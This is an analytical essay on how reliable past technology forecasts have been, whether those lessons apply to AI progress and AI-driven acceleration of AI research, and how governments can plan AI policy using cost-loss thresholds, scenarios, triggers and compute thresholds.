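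Counting the cases would be slow and might not succeed. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to study old forecasting exercises and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them, partly because forecasters were so often vague. Even a precise forecast can be hard to score. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published the essay, gives the example of a 1980 forecast that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, and the forecast didn't specify how close was close enough. Mullins could not settle 325 of 761 usable forecasts, for lack of time or evidence. The blog Cold Takes reports that a similarly wide search for systematic evidence on futurists also turned up little.

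### Separate questions, separate rates

We can't combine these numbers into one estimate of how often experts miss a break. That would require both the chance of a break and the chance that experts fail to forecast one that is coming, and only the first has even a rough estimate. A 37% success rate doesn't mean that experts miss 63% of breaks, because most of the failures are predicted events that came at the wrong time or not at all.

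The success rates also do not apply directly to forecasts of a break from a trend, because these samples include many forecasts that merely extended one, such as more computers in offices, and those probably did better than the rest. The evidence that experts expect too little change is stronger in some fields, such as the six energy technologies that Meng and colleagues studied and the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. But the same tournament's forecasters expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, so neither study gives a rate for technology in general.

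| Question | Best available rate | Sample | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a trend ever jump by a century's progress? | 32% | 38 trends, AI Impacts | Researchers looked for trends with jumps, so probably too high |
| Will it do so within ten years? | About 1% | Same trends | Same choice raises the rate; long ancient records lower it |
| Will its growth rate ever change sharply? | 39% | Same trends, Grace | Same choice, and only a quick count |
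| Will it break gradually, as sequencing costs did? | No sound number | – | The method tests each new record separately |
| Will experts forecast too little change? | No sound number | A few energy technologies and AI tests | Small, related samples from fast-moving fields |
| Will an event that experts forecast, and that happens, come early or late? | About equally often | 236 events, Mullins | Leaves out everything that never happened |
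| Will a forecast technology arrive roughly on time? | 37% | 128 forecasts, Mullins | Few documents; vague forecasts left out |
| Will it exist by the stated date? | 45% to 76% | 100 forecasts, Albright; 81, Kott and Perconti | Different standards, and mostly well-known authors |
| Will a predicted break arrive on time? | No sound number | – | Studies mix predicted breaks with extended trends |
| When a break comes, will experts have forecast it? | No sound number | – | Forecast lists leave out misses; jump lists leave out forecasts |

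## Whether the record carries over to AI

Past rates don't tell a planner directly how far to trust today's forecasts of AI. Anyone who wants to apply the record of other technologies has to argue by analogy, and the argument needs four premises:

1. Expert panels in several fields expected too little change.
2. Those fields are a fair sample of technologies.
3. AI resembles them in whatever caused the error.
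4. Experts assess AI today in the same way.

The argument's conclusion is that present assessments of AI probably predict too little change. If its four premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were true. But the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, so finding a false premise doesn't show that the assessments are sound.

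### Which fields, and who chose them

Panels in several fields expected too little change, above all for solar power, but other panels expected far too much of nuclear power, processor speeds and renewable hydrogen. Those overestimates would support the conclusion that experts expect too much of AI just as well as the underestimates would support the opposite.

A defender of the argument can answer that the record already includes AI. Forecasters badly underestimated AI test scores in 2021 and 2022, and if they still work the same way, they are probably still too cautious. This version of the argument is better because it doesn't depend on evidence from solar power. But it relies on a few related tests from a short period, and it assumes that forecasters have learned little from them.

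The claim that the fields are a fair sample is the weakest of the four. Nobody chose them at random, and in Mullins's broader collection, the forecast events that happened came earlier than predicted about as often as later. One reply is that AI belongs with technologies that were already growing fast and steadily. Forecasters did mostly underestimate solar power, batteries and the number of transistors on a chip. But processor speed and American electricity demand also grew fast and steadily until they stalled. Leaving these out because they later slowed would mean choosing the sample by its outcome.

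The cases do support the narrower claim that forecasters tend to underestimate steady exponential growth for as long as its cause lasts. Whether this applies to AI depends largely on whether the causes of its progress will last.

### Computing power is growing more slowly than in 2023

AI developers have improved their systems partly by using more computing power, so the supply of chips is the closest AI equivalent to yearly additions of solar capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that supply from financial reports, company statements and press coverage. It counts chips by the number of Nvidia H100s needed to do as many simple calculations per second, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. The estimates are rough, and most of their 90% ranges span a factor of about two.

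The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026 would have predicted 88-fold growth, but actual growth was about tenfold. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a similar factor.

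On these figures alone, this is probably not the end of a trend. The sixfold growth came in a single year, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, and one year is too short to establish a trend. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The earlier cases don't settle the question either. Growth in processor speed slowed before it stalled, but growth in renewable additions slowed in 2016 and then picked up again.

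Chip sales also understate how fast the leading companies can increase their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold in 2025. A company can grow faster than the world total only for a limited time. If a company started with a tenth of the world's computing power and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would own all the world's computing power in about five years.

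Computing power may also understate how well newer chips suit AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Funding is a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in that quarter. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year. A forecaster should ask who would pay for that, as with the 2,700 gigawatts that the old trend implied for American electricity.

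This dependence on investors is partly a similarity between AI and solar power, though people often treat it as a difference. Solar growth depended on governments' willingness to pay, and a change in Chinese electricity pricing helped end its run of records. Slower growth in spending need not mean slow progress in AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training compute to slow, but they still take seriously the possibility of a rapid advance to superintelligence in the next few years.

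### When AI does AI research

AI now does a good part of the work of building AI, whereas solar panels don't help design better solar panels. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the current debate back to this argument. For those who accept it, the solar record is too conservative a guide, because AI progress would speed up instead of merely continuing.

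From August to October 2026, staff of the testing organization METR worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

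The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to welcome a finding of fast progress.

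In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion and stresses that METR found no clear bottleneck, though he acknowledges that one may appear or the estimates may be wrong.

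Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first step of progress takes 12 months, and each step doubles the speed of research but makes the next step 1.5 times as much work. The steps then take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and even an endless series of them would fit into 48 months. If each step instead makes the next one 2.5 times as much work, they take 12, 15 and almost 19 months, so progress slows down even though AI keeps getting better at research.

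Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, fits a more detailed model to recent data, with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed. In this model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to take over more research tasks, because the tasks left to people would otherwise hold up the rest. AI also has to get more done per unit of computing power, because the fixed supply of chips would otherwise limit how much research it can do. Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough but that efficiency is very close to the threshold. The acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations, which leaves the outcome highly uncertain, and uncertainty about efficiency is the largest single reason.

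AI Impacts' older review, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), is sceptical, pointing out that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast and far enough to dominate the world. Solar power, for example, has one between sales and falling costs. AI Impacts would have found the argument stronger if quantitative models of the present relationships had implied very fast growth. METR's estimate and Tadepalli's model begin to provide such evidence, which weakens the 2018 judgment but doesn't overturn it.

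AI Impacts also examined arguments for a sudden jump near human-level AI that need no feedback loop, and found none of them compelling:

- Humans are vastly more successful than other apes despite a small evolutionary distance, so a small step in AI might also have huge effects. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at, and that language and shared inventions may explain more of our success than individual intelligence does.
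- Intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm, and finding it would bring a leap. But people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare.
- Once a human-level system exists, its makers can copy it cheaply and run huge numbers at once. But the copies would mostly replace slightly worse software that was already running everywhere.
- AI might cross a threshold at which it suddenly outcompetes people. But people differ widely in skill, and the comparison between people and machines varies from task to task.

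The reply about copies has held up, because companies already run vast numbers of systems only slightly weaker than their newest. The reply about simple algorithms is less convincing because it relies on the low base rate for technologies in general, and someone who thinks intelligence is unusual will not accept that comparison.

The writer Ramez Naam, a prominent sceptic, doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, though he has a good record on steep trends. The introduction to Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, credits him with predicting the solar and battery revolutions long before most people understood them. One person's record proves little, but predicting that a steep trend will continue is a separate judgment from predicting that it will become steeper.

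### Have forecasters already corrected?

Experts who were surprised in 2022 have had four years to adjust. Sarma and colleagues find that predicted dates for human-level AI have moved earlier in surveys, on prediction markets and in models that project from computing power. These models extend exponential trends, so if most assessments now did the same, the claim that experts still make assessments as they did before would be false.

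Repeated revisions in one direction can be a sign that forecasters are correcting too little, as they were in the International Energy Agency's renewables forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found most of them too slow. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own figures for the end of 2026, meant as a continuation of the trend, were also too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd considers them off by "only a little", but what they expected within six months took six to 18 months, up to three times as long.

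People close to the research were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

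The AI 2027 scenario also over-corrected, predicting faster progress than has occurred, though the gap has narrowed. In a preliminary update in July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of actual progress from about 65% of the predicted pace to 75%.

So the premise is true of only some assessments. A reader has reason to expect faster progress than superforecasters predict and slower progress than AI 2027 predicts. But Todd's 18 months cover a single wave of advances, so the groups' errors share a cause and may not persist.

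### No common ruler

Another objection is that the record of AI scores doesn't measure any one thing, so nobody can tell whether progress followed its trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. The aim was to forecast capability from trends such as growth in training compute, but the data did not allow it. Only seven systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon (here, the length of task a system completes half of the time). Developers of closed models mostly don't disclose training compute, and none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a METR result.

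The tests change too. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both an older and a newer version of its test. A doubling on the older version corresponded to a rise by a factor of about 2.3 on the newer one. A trend of doubling every seven months on the older version would therefore be a doubling in less than six months on the newer one, without any change in the systems. Because the comparison covers only seven systems, the true difference could be much smaller.

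Costa also found that 52 of the quantitative results in the audit (73%) came from METR's program. These results share tasks and methods, so they can't confirm one another as independent studies would. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

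These are good reasons to distrust a precise date for human-level AI or a precise figure for how much progress sped up, but weaker reasons to doubt the finding that forecasters expected too little. The 2021 forecasters predicted scores on a fixed mathematics test, so their predictions can be compared with the actual scores without a common scale. Checking whether AI has proved a given conjecture doesn't require a common scale either.

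Two measures also show AI progress speeding up in 2024, though by quite different amounts. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April, and METR's time horizon shows a 40% acceleration in October. Costa thinks forecasting is possible, but that forecasters should state which version of which test they mean and where they are extrapolating. Poor measurement widens the range of plausible outcomes in both directions, so it doesn't support a forecast of little change.

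### Fast capability, slow effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard AI as transformative, but they argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects on society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They want reformers to ask how trials could become faster, instead of ignoring the delay or treating it as permanent.

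They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They take self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular repeats of this test.

In September Narayanan gave a further reason for doubt. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. Narayanan expects the same in research, because people will still do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is evidence against this, at least for well-defined tasks. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) takes a middle position, that self-improvement is real but will not lead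 to a fast takeoff.

Kapoor and colleagues would reject the comparison between AI and solar power, at least for forecasts about effects on society. They could still accept that expert panels underestimated solar power, and even that forecasters still underestimate what AI can do. A solar panel supplies electricity once connected, but a hospital has to reorganize its work before AI changes much there. Genome sequencing, which became cheap long before it changed routine medicine, fits their view better.

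Cotra and Mowshowitz would reject the same premise for the opposite reason. Growth in solar power did not make solar research several times faster, so if AI does speed up AI research, even a forecaster who had fully learned from the solar record would underestimate AI progress. Both sides could therefore agree on every past case in energy and still disagree about AI.

METR differs from Kapoor and colleagues mainly on whether open-ended research will stay a human job. METR draws its evidence largely from tasks with clear answers, while Kapoor and colleagues draw theirs largely from tasks without them, so both findings may be correct for now. If expert reviewers begin to accept AI agents' papers, Kapoor and colleagues will lose one of their main reasons for doubting that AI can soon automate AI research. They could still be right about the pace of AI's effects, because a five-year drug trial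 takes five years however quickly AI found the drug.

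## Planning AI policy when forecasts err in both directions

AI policymakers have to decide now what to fund and regulate, even though forecasters disagree and past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. A simple calculation shows how likely a sharp change must be before it is worth preparing for.

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on staff and equipment for testing AI systems. If a dangerous system appeared and the government could not test it, the country would lose $50 billion. Call the cost of preparing C, the loss from being unprepared L, and the probability of the change p. Without preparation, the expected loss is p × L. Preparing is cheaper when C is smaller than that, so the rule is

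prepare if p > C / L.

Here the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

Plausible rates fall on both sides of the break-even rate. AI Impacts' historical trends suggest about a 1% chance that a given trend will jump by a century's progress within ten years. At that rate, the expected loss is only $500 million, so the government should not spend the money. But 39% of the same trends had a sharp change in their growth rate at some point. If each record covered 100 years and the risk was the same in every decade, the chance of such a change would be about 5% per decade. If each covered 300 years, it would be about 1.6%. For AI in particular, Tadepalli's model of automated research produced a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations.

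The rule can also show how large the loss must be, relative to the cost of preparing, for preparation to be worthwhile at a given probability. At 1%, the loss must be more than 100 times the cost, while at 49% it must be just over twice the cost. A planner may find it easier to judge the ratio of loss to cost than to choose among the probabilities.

### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule assumes that preparation prevents the whole loss, that the government must decide now, and that a false alarm wastes only the money spent. Dropping any of these assumptions raises the threshold.

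| Situation, with C = 1 and L = 50 | Prepare now if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Preparation prevents the whole loss | 2% |
| Preparation prevents 40% of the loss | 5% |
| A warning would come in time half of the time | 3.9% |
| A warning would come in time 90% of the time | 17% |
| Acting on a false alarm does further harm of 5 | 11% |
| Acting on a false alarm does further harm of 50 | 51% |

Governments can also prepare in stages. Suppose the first $200 million of spending would prevent 40% of a $50 billion loss, and another $800 million would prevent the rest. The first stage is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 1%, and the second if it is above about 2.7%. At 2%, buying both stages or neither has an expected cost of $1 billion, while buying only the first has an expected cost of $800 million.

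Waiting is cheap if a warning will arrive early enough to act on. If q is the chance that it does, the expected cost of waiting is

p × [q × C + (1 − q) × L],

because the government pays C when it gets a timely warning and L when it doesn't. This leaves out false warnings, which would make waiting somewhat more expensive. The value of waiting depends heavily on how long the preparation takes, since the same warning may be early enough for hiring ten engineers but too late for passing a law.

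If acting on a false alarm causes harm H, the threshold probability for acting becomes (C + H) / (L + H). Hospitals would have suffered this kind of harm if they had stopped training radiologists after Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction. If acting on a false alarm does as much harm as failing to act when the change comes, the government should act only when the change is more likely than not.

The calculation also applies to a slowdown. A country that builds power stations for data centers will lose money if AI investment collapses, and a country that builds none may run short of electricity if it doesn't. Each possibility needs its own values of C, L and p.

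### Four scenarios and no probabilities

A planner needs a probability to use the rule, but the best-known international documents on AI don't supply one. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD group of mostly wealthy countries, describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It calls all four plausible and states that "probabilities are not assigned". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from over 100 experts, uses the same four scenarios.

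The four scenarios resemble four ways of extending a trend. The stall is a no-change forecast, in which capabilities "remain largely unchanged". The slowdown is like a damped trend, and continued progress is like an exponential one. For the acceleration, Hobbs and colleagues started from how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete had been doubling, and assumed that each doubling would come 10% faster than the last.

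That assumption makes a large difference. Their information ends in October 2025, about 56 months before the middle of 2030. If the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows 256-fold in that time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it grows about 40,000-fold, and the formula gives an infinite length after 70 months. They compare this scenario with DNA sequencing, whose steepest fall in cost lasted only about four years.

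A reader can still get a rough idea of the odds. Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected by 2030, and the answers matched the two middle scenarios. This gives a vague central case, in which the experts had little confidence.

The lowest scenario is already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues listed creativity and novel problems among AI's weaknesses, and in their stall scenario, AI in 2030 handles tasks that take people hours. Williams reported that by November 2026, a mathematician and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. If progress stopped today, AI would stay well above the stall scenario, at least in mathematics. A no-change forecast has to start from what AI can do now, so a ministry that uses these scenarios should raise the lowest one before testing its plans against it.

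### A central case and a single projection

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares projections for the US Congress, publishes a central case. It sets its numbers to "fall in the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law" (CBO 2026), so it holds policy fixed, as the International Energy Agency's main scenarios did. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) shows inflation-adjusted growth averaging 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. It also gives ranges, such as a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%.

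AI accounts for very little of the projected growth. CBO expects it to raise annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, which adds that the previous outlook did not highlight generative AI. Over ten years, an extra 0.1 points a year makes the economy about 1% larger. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would put in "a bigger boost".

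Underestimating AI is not obviously dangerous for a budget office. Elmendorf and his coauthors modeled a severe case in which AI permanently displaces workers and almost all income goes to owners of capital. Federal debt was still 49 percentage points of GDP lower than in their baseline. Elmendorf stressed that the result assumes the government does nothing about the disruption, which he neither expects nor recommends. A labor ministry would consider the same case a disaster, so two parts of one government can reasonably use very different values of L.

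The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment by occupation ten years ahead. Its *Employment Projections* presents one scenario, in which productivity and technology advance as they have before. In the technical note, BLS writes that "the future is assumed to behave comparably to the past" and that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster. BLS did not assume faster productivity growth because it had no data on which industries would gain most and considered any adjustment "highly speculative".

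BLS defends its cautious projections by pointing out that new technology has usually changed occupations gradually. That is a fair reason to make the central projection cautious, but not to publish only one projection. Students, career counselors and state agencies use these projections to choose courses and fund training, although BLS says they are not a forecast. BLS also assumes full employment in the final year of the projection period, so its projections could not show mass unemployment from AI even if its economists expected it.

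In August 2026 BLS added ratings of how exposed each occupation is to AI. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that a rating is not a forecast of job growth or decline. Three of the ratings' five sources describe what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier, so a student who consults the ratings today is relying partly on information more than three years old. The other two sources use more recent data on what people actually do with AI.

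### Error bars and scenarios

The least disruptive way to plan for surprises is to keep a central forecast and widen the error bars around it. Officials budget for the central forecast and hold reserves for outcomes near either end of the range. But a range based on ordinary variation may be too narrow to include a break in the trend.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide a range of outcomes policy might have to cover. The working paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of a company that sells AI. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point. In its extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

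CBO sees a two-thirds chance that growth before adjusting for inflation will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. A single year of 15% real growth would raise that twelve-year average by about 1.1 points, almost the distance from the middle of the range to the top. A second such year would push the average above the range. CBO could widen the range to cover several such years, but a budget committee would learn little from a range that wide. The committee also couldn't tell from it whether growth might fall anywhere in the range or was likely to be at one end or the other.

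In scenario planning, officials describe a few distinct futures, test policies in each and look for one that works tolerably in all of them. *AI 2030 Scenarios*, from the British Government Office for Science, describes five futures for AI in 2030, with names that run from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". A ministry might find that a retraining program would be half empty in "Slow Burn" and overwhelmed in "Take-Off", and so design one that can expand quickly.

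But scenarios without probabilities can't show how much to spend. One common approach is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. In the example of testing AI systems, a government that fails to prepare could lose an extra $49 billion, while one that prepares needlessly wastes only $1 billion. By this standard, it should prepare whether the chance of a dangerous system is 10% or one in a million. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that arguments based on unequal costs can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

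One future can also turn into another. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. A government that had prepared for four smooth paths might then face the disruption of rapid progress with a tax base that had stopped growing.

### Rules that wait for a measurement

A third method is for policymakers to decide in advance how they will respond if AI systems become able to do certain things, without predicting when that might happen. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it automates more than half of AI research. The response then starts sooner if progress speeds up, and nobody has to act if it stalls.

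Triggers can fail because people may carry on as before after AI crosses a threshold. AI has passed professional examinations and exhausted tests that experts designed to last for years, yet policy "did not change dramatically in response to any single capability milestone", as Sarma and colleagues put it. They explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people argue about what a result means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They therefore prefer triggers that start a reassessment to "trip wires" that start an automatic response. This is sensible, but it loses some of the speed that made triggers attractive, because opponents of the response can contest the reassessment.

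AI companies have tried stronger versions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. It removed its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards.

That argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not stop its competitors. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and it makes pausing most damaging to a company just when a powerful model is about to appear. Governments that had counted on the commitment lost a safeguard they did not control. A trigger is more dependable if it binds all the main competitors and someone other than the company decides when it has been reached. Even then, the legislature or agency that made the rule can repeal it.

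### A fixed number in the law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computational operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, and it can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The Commission must report on the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that.

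A threshold based on training compute has the advantage that a developer can calculate a model's compute before training ends, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities needs a working model. But the threshold goes out of date. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. If it quadruples each year, a threshold that starts level with the leading models will be 1/256 of their compute four years later, and the law will cover many models that are far behind them.

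Developers also learn to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²³ after four years, and a developer could build it without coming near the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models for regulators who care about the newest systems and too few for those who care about a particular danger. The threshold also counts only the computation used in training, although companies increasingly improve results by using more computation when a model runs.

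Legislators could raise the threshold automatically each year, but that would also be a forecast. Suppose the threshold started at the training computation of the largest model and rose fourfold a year, while training computation grew only 2.5-fold. After four years the threshold would be more than six times above the largest model, and the law's presumption would apply to nobody. A fixed threshold is in effect a forecast of no change, and a rising one is an exponential extrapolation, so both can go wrong in the ways such forecasts usually do. Regular review corrects either mistake if it happens often enough.

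### The case against planning for a sharp change

Opponents of early action, whose case Sarma and colleagues set out, argue that it does great harm that is hard to see. Money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present problems. Complicated rules favor big companies with many lawyers over startups, and restrictions on openly available models concentrate power in a few laboratories. Rules may also hold back AI tools that defend against attacks. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued, so officials easily give them too little weight.

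These costs belong in C and H. Counting only a testing agency's budget in C makes the threshold too low. But the objections apply much more strongly to restrictions than to the agency, which doesn't prevent anyone from inventing things.

Governments may also be too eager to plan on sharp changes that are welcome. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* criticizes the Trump administration for "betting on a future that is very different than the past" by expecting a lasting productivity boom. Since 1948, American productivity growth has never stayed at 3% or more for longer than 12 months. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* adds that output per hour also rises when companies cut hours after a disruption. Output growth has barely changed from its 2013–2019 pace, while growth in labor input has slowed by about 1.3 points a year. The boom may therefore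 have little to do with AI, and if it fades, a government that has already spent the expected tax revenue will be left with the debt.

Another danger is that a policy may be hard to reverse when the forecast behind it proves wrong. France kept every reactor it had ordered to meet forecasts of electricity demand that proved too high, and an AI law may be just as hard to cancel once companies and regulators have built their work around it. An expiry date would help, though companies might then delay complying, hoping the law will lapse.

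False alarms can also damage an agency's credibility, even if it follows the C/L rule correctly. Suppose it prepares for ten independent threats, each with a 2% chance of happening. There is an 82% chance that none of them happens. In that case, a legislature that looks only at outcomes will think the agency was wrong ten times, and may cut its funding before a threat that would justify the funding occurs. Publishing the probability and the threshold beforehand would at least let critics check whether each decision was reasonable.

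### The case for starting before the evidence is in

People who favor early preparation reply that many preparations take more time than any warning is likely to give. Sarma and colleagues give unemployment as an example. Governments can wait for actual job losses before paying out more, but better unemployment insurance, retraining programs and benefits that follow workers between jobs take years of legislative and administrative work. If officials start this work only when layoffs begin, workers will go through the worst period without these programs.

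The rule's q is low for these measures, so waiting saves little. The International AI Safety Report describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems become more capable quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. The problem is worse because several of the largest advances in AI arrived when most forecasters expected something much smaller.

Some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues concede that, if these forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. They call this "an argument for urgency", but it is also a reason to prioritize the measures that can be ready soonest. A reform that takes six years would not help with a change that comes in three, however likely that change is, while a small team of government testers could be at work within months.

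Sarma and colleagues propose that the timing of a policy should depend on its subject. Security measures should begin as soon as a model shows a dangerous ability, before anyone sells the model. Support for research should continue at a steady rate. Economic help can wait for measurable effects, as long as the means of delivering it already exist. This approach avoids relying entirely on one forecast, and most of the early spending goes on expertise and testing that would be useful even if progress slowed. A government still has to estimate p when guarding against the two possible errors requires opposite actions, as in deciding whether to build a power station or restrict a model that may be harmless.
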